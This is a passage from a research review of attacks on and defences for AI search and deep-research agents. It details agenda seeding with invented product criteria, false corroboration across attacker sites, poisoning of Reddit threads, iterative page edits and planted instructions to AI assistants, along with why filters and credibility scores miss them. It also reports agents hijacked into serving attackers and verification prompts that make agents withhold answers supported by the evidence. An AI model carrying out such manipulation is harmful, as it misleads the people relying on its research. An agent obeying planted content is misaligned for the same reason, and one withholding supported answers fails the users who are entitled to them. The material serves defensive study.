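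A real embedding model accounts for related words and would probably score the ozone query higher. But the score still measures closeness of topic, so it can be low for a necessary research step that changes the topic and high for a manipulated step that stays on it.

### What ten questions can support

Root Query Anchoring, the defence from Pan and colleagues, puts the root question back into the prompt when the agent writes subtasks from what it has read, and again when it extracts findings and proposes further questions. The model then decides what is relevant, without embeddings or a threshold, so it could in principle keep the ozone query.

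They compared this with three other defences on ten questions, two from each of their five categories. All figures in the table come from runs under attack with five planted documents.

| Defence | PRISM | Report quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 0.500 |
| Removing text that a language model finds improbable | 29.3% | 0.497 |
| Paraphrasing | 24.6% | 0.489 |
| Retrieving more documents | 23.9% | 0.506 |
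| Repeating the root question in prompts | 18.3% | 0.617 |

The fall from 38.5% to 18.3% with the defence is large, but averages over ten questions can vary a lot. Without the defence, the same attack averaged 26.4% over all 25 questions, 12 points less than on these ten. That difference is more than half the improvement from the defence.

Pan and colleagues repeated the test on two other open-source agents, this time reporting standard deviations. DeerFlow's average fell from 15.9% to 6.6% (standard deviations 17.0 and 11.1 points), and Perplexica's fell from 7.5% to 4.0% (6.3 and 4.6 points). If the runs with and without the defence are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for the change runs from a rise of about 4 points to a fall of about 23 for DeerFlow, and from a rise of about 2 points to a fall of about 9 for Perplexica. Both intervals include zero. Both sets of runs used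 the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison might give a clearer answer.

All three agents improved, which is some evidence for the defence, although they shared the same ten questions. The results justify a larger trial, but they are too few to show how much the defence helps or whether it beats retrieving more documents.

Pan and colleagues attribute the higher quality to reports staying on topic, which their measure rewards. The new prompts also asked for follow-up questions on varied aspects of the topic, such as different periods, places and mechanisms, so broader coverage may explain part of the improvement. The quality scores come from runs under attack, so they don't show how the defence affects ordinary research.

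They also did not test an adaptive attack. They expect that an attacker could keep planted documents in the evidence by matching the wording of the root question.

### Changing what the agent compares

Luo and colleagues tested an attack they call agenda seeding. The attacker invents a criterion for comparing products and publishes test results in which the target product does well on it, but gives no instructions and never claims that the product is the best overall.

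The researchers built an offline collection of web pages covering 20 categories of consumer product, with five fictional products in each so that the agents could not rely on what they had learned in training. In each category, one product was clearly the best, leading on three of four ordinary criteria, and the attacker's target ranked third. Each category had 18 honest pages in the full collection and six in a thinner version meant to resemble a less discussed topic. A simple agent searched for three rounds and then wrote a report ranking the products.

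The attacker could add three pages. For portable power stations, one page was a buying guide that agreed with the honest reviews and did not mention the target. It introduced a "Transient Load Stability Index" and claimed that most reviews overlook it. The other two pages, a laboratory report and a technical explainer, stated that the target was far ahead on this index.

For comparison, Luo and colleagues tested ordinary promotion under the same three-page limit. These pages described the target as the best and cited invented experts and statistics. In another variant, each page also included an instruction for AI assistants to recommend the target.

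| Attack | Target ranked first, full collection | Target ranked first, thin collection | Best product ranked first, full collection | Best product ranked first, thin collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Promotion | 0% | 6% | 98% | 93% |
| Promotion with an instruction | 5% | 1% | 94% | 98% |
| Agenda seeding | 16% | 28% | 80% | 64% |

The study includes 3,520 runs, but that total covers every variant and defence. Each percentage in this table comes from 100 runs.

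The promotional pages failed even though the agents read them every time and nearly always cited them. Honest reviews contradicted them, and the agents sided with the majority. No honest page mentioned the invented criterion, so none contradicted the claims about it.

On the thin collection, agenda seeding put the target first in 47.5% of runs with Qwen3.8-Flash, 30% with Kimi-K3 and 7.5% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek mentioned the invented criterion in every report but rarely based its ranking on it. A model can therefore read about a false criterion without changing its conclusion, so a defence applied after retrieval could still work.

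The attack is designed to steer the agent's next query, which probably helps the attacker but isn't always necessary. Agents searched for the invented criterion in 72% of runs on the full collection and 88% on the thin one. But their first, general searches had often already found the target's test results or the explainer, in 40% of runs on the full collection and 82% on the thin one. Limiting Qwen and DeepSeek to one round of searching on the full collection lowered the attack's success rate from 12.5% to 6.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

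### Four defences against an invented criterion

Luo and colleagues ran four defences with Qwen and DeepSeek on both collections, with 160 runs for each result.

| Defence | Target ranked first under attack | Best product ranked first under attack | Best product ranked first with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% |
| Injection detection | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% |
| Query anchoring | 20.0% | 75.0% | 100% |
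| Verification prompts | 8.8% | 66.2% | 86.2% |
| Provenance tagging | 15.0% | 78.1% | 100% |

**Injection detection.** A language model checked each new page for text that tried to command an AI and discarded any page that contained it. When the promotional pages contained instructions, this check reduced the number of runs in which the target ranked first from five to none. It flagged no honest pages, but it also flagged none of the agenda-seeding pages, which contained no commands. It increased the number of tokens processed per run by about 69%.

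**Query anchoring.** The embedding threshold caught some manipulated queries. It reduced the share of runs in which the agent searched for the invented criterion from 75.6% to 54.4%, but the target still came first just as often. This was partly because the first round of searching had often already found the criterion, and partly because manipulated and ordinary queries had overlapping similarity scores. Queries naming the invented criterion had a median similarity of 0.42 to the root question, compared with 0.60 for ordinary follow-ups. The threshold removed 39.2% of the queries naming the criterion and 9.1% of the ordinary follow-ups, and a higher threshold would have removed more of both.

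Luo and colleagues describe this test as following *FORGE*, but the two defences work differently, so the failure of an embedding threshold does not show that repeating the root question in prompts would also fail. It might, since the invented criterion looks relevant to anyone comparing products, but neither study tested repeating the question against such a criterion.

**Verification prompts** told the agent to cross-check its sources, distrust criteria that only a few sources mentioned, and rely on independently confirmed claims. They reduced attack success the most, and with Kimi on the full collection they lowered it from 30% to zero. However, agents often avoided the attacker's product by recommending nothing. They named no winner in 12.5% of runs without an attack and 22.5% of runs under attack. Under attack, the best product came first less often with these prompts than without them.

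Withholding a recommendation from one honest user in eight when the evidence clearly supports an answer is a serious drawback, even though giving no recommendation does less harm than giving a manipulated one.

**Provenance tagging**, a defence designed by Luo and colleagues, tracks why the agent ran a search. If a follow-up query contains a named concept that only one site has mentioned so far, the system tags the query and labels the pages first found through it. It then tells the agent not to let a criterion decide its conclusion if only those pages support it. In the purifier example, three laboratory reports found by searching for "smoke rebound index" would not count as independent evidence that the index matters.

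Tagging prevented eight of the attack's 32 successes and did not affect recommendations when there was no attack. It took effect in only 21.2% of attacked runs, because the agent must first encounter the concept on a single site. Luo and colleagues then replaced the attacker's technical explainer with a second buying guide on another site, keeping the total at three pages. Against this adaptive attack, tagging reduced success only from 18.8% to 17.5%, a difference of two runs. Two sites appeared to support the criterion, but one attacker controlled both, an example of false corroboration (see "Simulated web searches with false authority and false agreement").

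The collection was tiny compared with the web and was searched with a simple keyword search engine, so the percentages are poor estimates of the risk in commercial products. The reasons the defences failed are more likely to apply to those products, because an invented criterion would not look more like a command or less like part of the topic in a larger collection.

### Guardrails at several stages

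A system can place checks at several stages if no single check catches everything. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepResearchGuard, which uses language models to examine the user's request, the research plan, the sources and the finished report.

The guards for the request, plan and report rate the severity of each problem from 1 to 3. At the highest severity, the system stops or, if the problem is in the plan, may ask for a new plan. At lower severities, it edits the text and continues. If a guard's confidence falls below a threshold, a person can accept or change its decision. The threshold rises after signs of trouble, such as severity increasing from one stage to the next, so people review more cases.

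The source guard checks for malicious addresses and content, then rates each source from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, authority and timeliness and averages the three ratings. A page rated 5 for helpfulness and timeliness but 1 for authority therefore scores 3.7, which is fairly good. The attacker's laboratory report on the Transient Load Stability Index might score about the same.

Huang and colleagues tested the system on 828 requests. Many came from earlier safety benchmarks and included harmful requests and harmless ones that resembled them. Others contained typing errors, broken formatting or demands large enough to overload the agent. Across five language models, they report that the defence success rate improved by 16.53% and false rejections fell to 6%.

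These headline figures mainly concern what users ask for. Agenda seeding starts with an honest request and ends with a harmless-looking report about power stations, so the guards on the request and the report would have little to flag. The plan guard could in principle check where a new criterion came from, but the benchmark does not focus on pages that introduce one. The benefit of several checks also depends on whether they miss the same attacks (see "What can be proved about filtering and combining checks").

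### Finding the step where an agent went wrong

A monitor could also search an agent's whole sequence of actions for the point where the agent stopped serving the user. Building one requires examples with that point marked. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) provides 12,536 synthetic records of agents working with email, banking, the web, code and medical files. Each of the 71,024 steps is labeled as benign, an injection point (the agent reads a planted instruction and later follows it), hijacked (the agent acts for the attacker), or a failed injection (the agent reads the instruction and refuses).

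The collection includes 5,536 successful attacks, 1,500 failed ones and 1,500 legitimate tasks that look suspicious, such as a request to forward a report to the company's own audit address. A detector that reacts to alarming words will do badly on the last two groups.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained a deliberately simple detector on six features, including the number of steps and whether the agent contacted an outside address. The detector did not use the order of events.

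| Type of record | Share flagged as a successful attack |
|---|---|
| Agent serves the attacker until the end | 88.0% |
| Agent serves the attacker for one or two steps, then returns to the task | 8.2% |
| Agent continues the task and slips in one hijacked step later | 23.1% |
| Failed attack | 18.7% |
| Suspicious-looking but legitimate task | 11.6% |
| Ordinary task | 10.5% |

Overall, the simple detector found 55.4% of successful attacks. Pinjari and Saint-Germain conclude that catching the rest requires a model of the whole sequence. That is plausible, especially for brief detours, but the simple detector's poor result does not show that a better one would succeed.

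Asking a language model to judge the records did not work either. When the model that had generated the records reviewed them, it flagged 1,494 of the 1,500 legitimate tasks that looked suspicious, but a manual check of 1,200 records found 99.6% of the labels correct.

The artificial data also contains shortcuts. In four of the five areas, most fictional users appear in only one type of record. A program that looked up the user's details in the training data identified successful attacks with 86.1% accuracy, compared with 55.8% for always answering "no attack". Pinjari and Saint-Germain recommend hiding the names and addresses or testing on users who do not appear in the training data.

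For search agents, the larger limitation is that every attack in AgentDrift contains an instruction. Agenda seeding works without one, because the agent reads about a criterion on a page and looks it up, as a careful shopper might. AgentDrift doesn't label the page that introduced the criterion, so a detector trained on it would have no examples of this kind of manipulation.

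## Experiments with credibility scores for sources

The invented laboratory report on power stations contained no commands and stayed on topic, so injection detection and query anchoring had little to detect. Checking who published it might have helped, but Luo and colleagues note that most deep research agents leave judging credibility to the language model.

A source credibility score is a number that rates how trustworthy a source is. A person can set the score, or a system can estimate it from agreement between sources, links between pages or the text itself. The system can use the score to exclude documents, rerank them, weight their votes or reduce the model's attention to them. An experiment that supplies correct scores shows how well a system can use them, but not whether anyone could obtain them.

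### Multiplying relevance by credibility

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a very simple scheme:

score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × λ(s)

Here sim(q, d) is the embedding similarity between the question and the document, and λ(s) is the credibility of the document's source type. The credibility values were set by hand: 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers, 0.90 for government pages, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for reports by organisations, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user-written text, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text. The system fetches three times as many documents as it needs, ranks them by this score and keeps those with the highest scores.

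Suppose a search about air purifiers returns five documents, and the language model will see only the top three. The relevance values below are invented, and the credibility values are the ones just listed.

| Document | Relevance | Rank by relevance | Credibility | Relevance × credibility | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's buying guide, on a blog | 0.92 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.460 | 4 |
| Forum thread | 0.86 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.344 | 5 |
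| Newspaper review | 0.78 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.585 | 2 |
| Government page on wildfire smoke | 0.70 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.630 | 1 |
| Peer-reviewed study of filters | 0.60 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.570 | 3 |

The credibility values push the attacker's guide from first place to fourth, so the model never receives it. If the blog is presented as a testing institute and the system labels the guide as an organisation's report, the guide's credibility rises to 0.70 and its score to 0.644, which puts it back in first place even though the other four labels are correct.

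A less credible document wins whenever its advantage in relevance is larger than its disadvantage in credibility. The guide is 1.31 times as relevant as the government page. If the guide counts as a blog post, the government page is 1.8 times as credible, so the guide loses. If it counts as an organisation's report, the government page is only 1.29 times as credible, so the guide wins.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon used ten questions and 120 health documents, including ten planted documents with misleading or false medical claims. Ranking by credibility as well as similarity raised the share of relevant documents in the top five from 48% to 72%. The planted documents filled 14 of the 50 top-five places, down from 16 with similarity alone. Their number fell for four questions, rose for two and stayed the same for four.

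That reduction is small, given that the planted documents were accurately labeled as AI-generated or user-written and therefore had some of the lowest scores available. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon suggest that reranking sometimes pushed legitimate documents with low scores below the planted ones. For instance, a legitimate page from an unknown source has a lower credibility score than a planted forum post.

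The improvement in relevance is also hard to interpret. A document counted as relevant if it was on topic, even if it was false, and in such a small collection the credible source types may simply have covered the chosen topics better. On four of the questions, the benefit depended heavily on the gap between the highest and lowest credibility values. The share of relevant documents was 50% without the scores, 55% with a gap of 0.25 and 80% with a gap of 0.65.

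The paper leaves forged source labels to future work. One figure caption describes "spoofed" documents as harder to suppress, but the paper gives no method or numbers for such a test. Since a single wrong label can reverse a ranking, a test with forged labels is probably the most important missing experiment.

An optional step in their system could even help an attacker. It raises a document's credibility according to its three nearest neighbours in the collection:

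λ′(d) = λ(d) + 0.1 × Σ sim(d, n) × λ(n)

The adjusted credibility score cannot exceed 1. An AI-generated fake whose neighbours are three peer-reviewed papers, each with a similarity of 0.9, would rise from 0.30 to 0.56, while a real paper could rise only from 0.95 to 1. The adjustment made little difference in the small collection tested.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

Setting scores by hand requires someone to classify every source. Links between pages offer an alternative. PageRank, the method on which Google built its search engine, gives each page an authority a(p):

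a(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ a(u)/L(u)

The sum covers every page u that links to p, L(u) is the number of links on page u, N is the number of pages, and d is a constant, often 0.85. Each page divides its authority among the pages it links to. Because the calculation does not involve judging the text, applying it to the whole web takes relatively little computation, but it measures a page's links rather than its accuracy.

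Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate accuracy more directly by checking how often a source agrees with the others. Their method, RA-RAG, works as follows:

1. Each of the N sources starts with the same weight, vᵢ = 1.
2. For each of a set of test questions, the language model answers from each source separately. The system groups answers with the same meaning and chooses the answer with the largest total weight.
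3. The reliability of source i, written ŵᵢ, is the share of its answers that match the chosen ones. Answers of "I don't know" do not count.
4. The source's new weight is vᵢ = N × ŵᵢ − 1. The system repeats steps 2 and 3 with the new weights until they settle.

With nine sources, one that matches 90% of the time gets a weight of 7.1, and one that matches 10% of the time gets −0.1. When a user asks a question, the system works down the list from the most reliable source until it has four sources with an answer, then takes a weighted vote:

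ŷ = the answer u with the largest Σ vᵢ × 1(ŷᵢ = u)

The term 1(ŷᵢ = u) equals 1 if source i gave answer u and 0 otherwise.

Hwang and colleagues simulated the sources. GPT-4o-mini wrote true and false documents for 1,600 questions from each of three question sets. For each set, the researchers used 200 questions to estimate the sources' reliability and the other 1,400 to test the answers. In the harshest version, nine sources each covered 60% of the questions, and each source was either 90% or 10% reliable. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions with Llama-3-8B, a small open model.

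| Unreliable sources among nine | Ordinary RAG | Equal votes | RA-RAG | Votes weighted by true reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 4 | 45.8% | 63.4% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| 5 | 40.9% | 55.7% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

The estimated scores worked about as well as the true ones, even with seven unreliable sources out of nine. The method relies on agreement between sources, and it still worked because the simulation drew each unreliable source's false answer at random from nine options, so these sources seldom agreed with one another. With seven unreliable sources, the correct answer received an average of 1.5 votes per question, compared with 0.43 for each false answer. Giving every source an equal vote still often failed on a single question, but over 200 questions the correct answer's lead was enough to identify the reliable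 sources.

If the seven sources had all given the same false answer, that answer would have received about 3.8 votes. The first round would usually have treated it as correct and rated the colluding sources highly reliable, and later rounds would have reinforced the mistake. Hwang and colleagues did not test this attack, which one person with several websites could attempt.

The method also has to check that an answer came from the source. When the retrieved documents were irrelevant, the model still answered 26.1% of TriviaQA questions correctly, presumably from what it had learned in training. An unreliable source then gets credit for facts it never published. RA-RAG therefore uses another model to check whether the documents support each answer, and changes unsupported answers to "I don't know". This lowered the share of correct answers from irrelevant documents to 4.2%. In a test with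 four unreliable sources that covered few questions, removing the check reduced accuracy from 53.7% to 49.0%.

Checking whether sources covered the question, as well as how reliable they were, also improved accuracy in a simulation with 1,000 sources. Choosing the four most reliable sources overall gave 68.9% accuracy, while choosing the four most reliable ones that had an answer gave 76.8%.

Hwang and colleagues then tried the estimation step on three real sources, using evidence from Google News about each claim. For two politicians, they estimated that 17.5% and 53.9% of the collected claims were true, compared with 16.5% and 60.6% according to PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation. For an account on X that posts breaking news, the estimate was 66.0%, compared with 73.8% from a manual check.

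These are good estimates, but PolitiFact had already published verdicts on the politicians' claims, and Google News may well have returned those verdicts or articles about them. The system judged individual claims less accurately for the X account (79.5% correct) than for the politicians (94.9% and 93.2%). Hwang and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of other coverage of recent events. An attacker is likely to prefer subjects with little coverage.

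### Reducing the model's attention

Excluding a document with a low score also removes anything useful in it. *CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the document but reduces its influence inside the language model. A model contains many attention heads, components that give each earlier token a weight as the model processes text. Each head's weights add up to 1.

CrAM first rescales the credibility scores of the retrieved documents:

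s̄ = (s − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

It then multiplies the attention weight aₖ of each token k by the rescaled score of its document and divides by the total, so that the new weights add up to 1 again:

aₖ* = aₖ × s̄ₖ / Σ aⱼ × s̄ⱼ

Tokens outside the documents, such as the question, have s̄ = 1. Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its attention to a false document with a score of 1, 0.3 to a true one with a score of 10, and 0.1 to the question. The documents' rescaled scores are 0 and 1, so the new weights are 0, 0.75 and 0.25.

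Scores of 8 and 9 would give the same weights. The rescaling always reduces the lowest score to 0, so a document only slightly less credible than the rest gets no attention from the chosen heads. This could discard useful evidence when every document is fairly good.

Deng and colleagues change only some of the heads. To choose them, they use 100 questions to measure how much the probability of a false answer falls when a head ignores the document supporting that answer, then select the heads with the largest effects. For Llama-3-8B on Natural Questions, accuracy was 36.9% when they changed only the selected heads and 22.4% when they changed every head.

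In the main experiment, the model received four documents from Wikipedia and one false document written by GPT-3.5. Deng and colleagues tested two kinds of score. The "given" scores were correct by design, with 10 for each Wikipedia document and 1 for the false one. The estimated scores were GPT-3.5's own ratings of each document. The figures below are for Llama-3-8B and are based on exact matches with the reference answer.

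| Condition | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Four good documents, no false one | 33.1% | 64.3% |
| False document added, no defence | 16.0% | 36.8% |
| Estimated scores included in the prompt | 24.2% | 49.5% |
| Documents with low estimated scores excluded | 26.6% | 57.7% |
| CrAM with estimated scores | 30.7% | 62.2% |
| CrAM with given scores | 36.9% | 64.4% |

With estimated scores, CrAM beat simple exclusion by 4.1 and 4.5 points. Its lead for the other two models was 1.4 to 2.6 points. Replacing given scores with estimated ones lowered CrAM's performance on Natural Questions by 6.0 to 8.5 points, depending on the model. On that question set, better scores would have helped more than a better way of using them. The pattern on TriviaQA was mixed.

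Strangely, CrAM with given scores did better on Natural Questions with the false document than the ordinary system did without it. Deng and colleagues suspect that some false documents revealed the right answer by denying it, for instance by stating that Einstein, not Röntgen, won the first Nobel Prize in Physics. A more careful attacker would leave the right answer out of the false document.

Including the scores in the prompt is far simpler than using CrAM, but its effect depends on the model. It helped Llama-3-8B considerably, while the accuracy of Llama-2-13B on TriviaQA fell from 28.0% to 20.5% with estimated scores. CrAM requires access to the model's internal calculations, so developers cannot use it with a closed model through an ordinary API.

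ReliabilityRAG also uses reliability to choose among conflicting documents, with a formal guarantee (see "What can be proved about filtering and combining checks").

### Looking for an interest in the answer

A manufacturer may publish accurate information about filters and still be a poor judge of which purifier is best. Zhou, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, therefore score a page for a particular question instead of giving its publisher one permanent score:

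S = (I × A × O × P)^(1/4)

I is the publisher's stake in the answer, A is how strongly the page argues for one side, O is how poorly it discloses the stake, and P is how independent it appears. Each rating is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A high value is a reason for suspicion, unlike in the scores above.

Suppose a purifier manufacturer runs a review site without disclosing its ownership. Ratings of 1 for I, 0.75 for A, 1 for O and 0.75 for P give a score of 0.87. If the same text appeared on the manufacturer's official site, P might be 0, which would make the score 0. The formula is meant to detect hidden interests, so a page that is open about its interests can get a low score. Zhou and colleagues stress that a low score does not mean a page is safe.

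After scoring a page, the system can pass it, pass it with a note about the publisher's interest, exclude it or send it for review. To save work, the system first predicts from the question whether its pages need checking. The rule behind this prediction averages the page scores, giving more weight to higher-ranked pages. It selects a question if the average is at least 0.5 and at least two pages score 0.5 or more.

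Two reviewers scored 200 real pages, ten for each of 20 questions. They could not resolve 14 pages, mostly because of access problems. Of the other 186 pages, 72 scored at least 0.5. The share scoring that high was 55.3% for product recommendations and for software comparisons, but 19.6% for health, finance and local services. The reviewers rated different pages, so their rate of agreement is unknown.

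The selection rule chose two of the 20 questions. Those two had 20 pages between them, so at least 52 of the 72 high-scoring pages belonged to questions the rule would have skipped. Checking every page individually would catch them but would take more work.

Zhou and colleagues also calculated the effect of excluding every page that the reviewers had scored at 0.5 or above. The system would keep 61.7% of the evidence, with higher-ranked pages weighted more heavily, and 19 of the 20 questions would still have at least three pages. Because this calculation uses the reviewers' scores, it shows the result for a system that matched their judgment perfectly. A larger test with 20,000 entries is weak as independent evidence because it used synthetic data that the researchers had adjusted to match the average ratings of the real pages.

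They did not generate any answers, so the study does not show whether excluding or labelling these pages would improve answers. Adding a note seems particularly worth testing because it would keep the evidence, but a model could ignore the note or leave it out of its answer.

### When a familiar page contains someone else's text

Most publisher scores assume that a publisher's record predicts the quality of its next page, which is a weak assumption for sites where strangers can add text. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) tested it with an attack called WARP. The attacker finds a user-written page that keeps appearing in searches on a topic, such as a Reddit thread, and adds a short recommendation to it.

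In one example, a sentence added to a thread about restaurants in Austin led an agent to recommend a nonexistent restaurant, Sol Azteca, alongside real ones. The agent cited the thread as its source.

The study tested three open-source research agents on 176 questions across 11 topics. Sites with user-written content supplied 17% to 23% of the pages the agents retrieved, and the same pages often appeared for different questions. For each agent and topic, the researchers chose the user-written page that the agent had retrieved most often. They added about 13 words to that page's snippet by intercepting the search results, so they never changed the live web.

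| Agent | Search returned the edited page | Report cited the page | Report mentioned the planted name | Mentioned the name when the page was returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The paper's abstract describes 38% to 51% as the rate at which reports cited the attacker's content. Those figures are in the last column of the detailed results. Over all runs, 34% to 61% of reports cited the edited page, and 22% to 37% mentioned the planted name.

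These conditions favoured the attacker in some ways. Zhang and colleagues knew which pages each agent had retrieved, and the new words always appeared in a snippet that normally contained only about 25 words. A real attacker would also have to wait for the search engine to index the edit and hope that moderators did not remove it first.

In another test, the agents received full Reddit threads, with about 130 words added at the end of up to three threads per topic. The planted text made up 0.5% to 3.9% of what the agents retrieved, but 18% to 31% of all reports still mentioned the name, so the attack does not depend on short snippets.

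Some topics were much harder to attack than others. When the search returned the edited page, 45% to 100% of reports on roadside assistance mentioned the planted company, compared with 0% to 30% for a planted cryptocurrency. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models were more sceptical of an unknown cryptocurrency. The team also ran 460 questions about medical supplements through Co-STORM, and 10% of the reports mentioned a compound that does not exist.

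Reddit is less reputable than a medical journal, and the hand-set values from Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon would already give user-written text only 0.40. The result is a bigger problem for scores based on links, search rank or past usefulness, because an old thread can score well on all three before an attacker adds a comment, and the comment then benefits from the thread's score.

Giving every such site a score of zero stops this attack if the list of sites is complete. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight sites for Co-STORM, the average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and the average quality rating fell from 4.30 to 4.26 on a scale of 1 to 5. They warn that these ratings may not capture the loss of personal experience and community knowledge. Still, the measured losses were small, and blocking looks reasonable for questions where first-hand accounts matter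 little.

In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) tested pages with a more ordinary kind of authority. They asked two Claude models to recommend restaurants, hotels and wildlife tours, then edited one of the retrieved pages to promote a real business that the model had usually left out. The set of pages and their order stayed fixed, so the attacker did not have to get the edited page retrieved. The attacker had up to 20 attempts and saw the model's ranking after each one.

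The chosen business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials, but in none of the 160 runs with the original pages. Replaying the successful edits in new sessions put the business first again 93.6% of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.3% with Claude Sonnet 5. Only 12 trials succeeded on the first attempt, so an attacker who could not see the results would have done much worse.

The 124 trials covered only eight combinations of question and model. In six of these, the edited page was an independent blog or guide, which a publisher score might well rate as fairly trustworthy. In the other two, it was the business's own website. When the full range of edits was used, the attack succeeded in 24 of 46 trials on guides and 16 of 46 on the businesses' own sites. The questions also differed, so these rates are not directly comparable.

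Plain claims in the visible text worked in 10 of 12 trials, and instructions to the model worked in 2 of 12. Caville and colleagues found that Sonnet sometimes recognised the instructions and named the page that contained them, but was less consistent with claims that looked like normal web content.

In one run, Sonnet at first attributed an invented rating to the business, writing that it "markets itself as" top-rated. Once the business reached first place, Sonnet stated the rating as fact. This is a problem for the score from Zhou and colleagues. The score can be 0 for a business's own website because nobody would mistake the site for an independent source, but a reader of the final answer no longer knows where the rating came from.

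### Scoring a page or a passage

Hwang and colleagues point out that a source in their system can be a single social media account instead of a whole site. Scoring each account would distinguish a new Reddit user from the thread's established contributors.

Smaller units, however, have shorter records. In RA-RAG's formula, an account that has answered one test question and agreed with the majority has a reliability of 1. With nine sources, it gets a weight of 8, more than the 7.1 for a source that agreed on 180 of 200 questions. An attacker could therefore gain a high score by repeating a few well-known facts. Starting new accounts at a low score would prevent this, but it would also penalise honest newcomers and would not protect against hacked accounts, a risk that Hwang and colleagues acknowledge.

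A system could also compare a page with an earlier copy and treat recent additions as unproven. This would separate the new comment in a WARP attack from the older text around it. But people often search the web for recent information, so the system would also treat much of what they want as unproven. None of these studies tested the idea.

A passage can be scored from its text alone, without any history of its source. The estimated scores in the CrAM experiments were produced this way. They helped, though on Natural Questions they helped less than correct scores did. The false documents in those experiments contradicted four good ones, whereas a planted recommendation for an unknown restaurant may not contradict anything.

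Zhang and colleagues also tested whether unusual wording reveals planted text. They compared 300 snippets containing planted text with 300 ordinary ones, using three measures of how predictable the wording was to a language model. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the measures scored between 0.62 and 0.68. The planted text was more fluent, so a filter for odd wording would have removed honest comments first.

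Caville and colleagues suggest reducing the weight of a ranking that only one page supports, but they did not test this. Provenance tagging did something similar in the power station experiment, and the attacker needed only a second site to defeat it. The approach would also hurt honest businesses, because a good restaurant that opened last month and has one enthusiastic review would look much like Sol Azteca.

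## Experiments with filters that judge the text of retrieved documents

The Sol Azteca recommendation appeared in an established Reddit thread, so a score for the site could not distinguish it from other content there. A content filter instead compares a document with the question, the other retrieved documents, or what the language model learned in training.

Most of these filters target the poisoning attack by Zou and colleagues, in which a language model writes several documents for one question, all with the same false answer. In an example from *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a user asks what a football statistics federation voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. The correct answer is the world's best goalkeeper. Five of the ten retrieved passages come from the attacker, and each states in slightly different words that he was the world's best defender.

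Those five passages may have unusual wording, especially if the attacker added a string of words to raise their rank. They are probably more alike than passages by five independent writers would be. They contradict a genuine passage that describes him as a goalkeeper, and perhaps also what the model learned in training. They may also have an unusual influence on the answer, if the model writes "defender" with them and "goalkeeper" without them.

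Legitimate documents can have these features too. A poor translation reads oddly, newspapers print near-identical agency reports, and a page with new facts contradicts older pages and the model's memory. If only one retrieved page contains the right answer, removing it will change the model's answer.

### Unusual wording

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, calculate it on a logarithmic scale:

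f = −(1/n) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Here n is the number of words, and p is the probability the model assigns to each word given the words before it. If every word had a probability of 1/10, f would be 2.3. For a string of unrelated words, f would be much higher.

A false claim written in ordinary prose does not necessarily score high. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, found that the scores of planted and honest documents overlapped considerably. Cheng and colleagues tested a filter that used the perplexity of the whole text against the attack by Zou and colleagues. It flagged a larger share of honest texts than planted ones on both Natural Questions (69.7% against 59.3%) and HotpotQA (70.4% against 41.3%).

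Their own filter, RAGuard, looks for a change of style within a document. The parts of a planted text that serve the retriever and the language model may differ in how predictable they are. RAGuard works as follows:

1. It retrieves 15 texts instead of the usual five, in the hope of including more honest ones.
2. It splits each text in two and calculates the perplexity of each part.
3. It compares the results with those for 1,000 texts sampled from the collection. It flags a text if the difference between the parts is in the highest or lowest 2.5%, or if the larger of the two values is in the highest 2.5%.
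4. It also flags a text whose similarity to the question is in the highest 2.5%.
5. It removes every flagged text and gives the model up to five of those that remain.

Cheng and colleagues tested RAGuard on 100 questions from each dataset, with five planted texts per question. RAGuard caught 96.2% of the planted texts on Natural Questions, 92.4% on MS MARCO and 94.1% on HotpotQA. It also flagged 2.8%, 3.9% and 9.9%, respectively, of the texts that were not planted.

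These results are good, but they do not seem consistent with the published similarity rule. The highest 2.5% of the Natural Questions collection is about 67,000 texts. The 15 texts that the retriever ranks closest to the question should nearly all be among them, whether honest or planted, so the rule would discard almost everything retrieved. The experiments flagged only 2.8% of honest texts, so they presumably used a different comparison, which another team would need to know to repeat them.

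### Words from the question and the answer

A planted document has to match the question and also contain the attacker's answer. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, try to detect this combination. Their filter, FilterRAG, has a small language model answer the question from one document at a time. It then calculates:

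density = occurrences of words that match the question or answer / number of different words in the document

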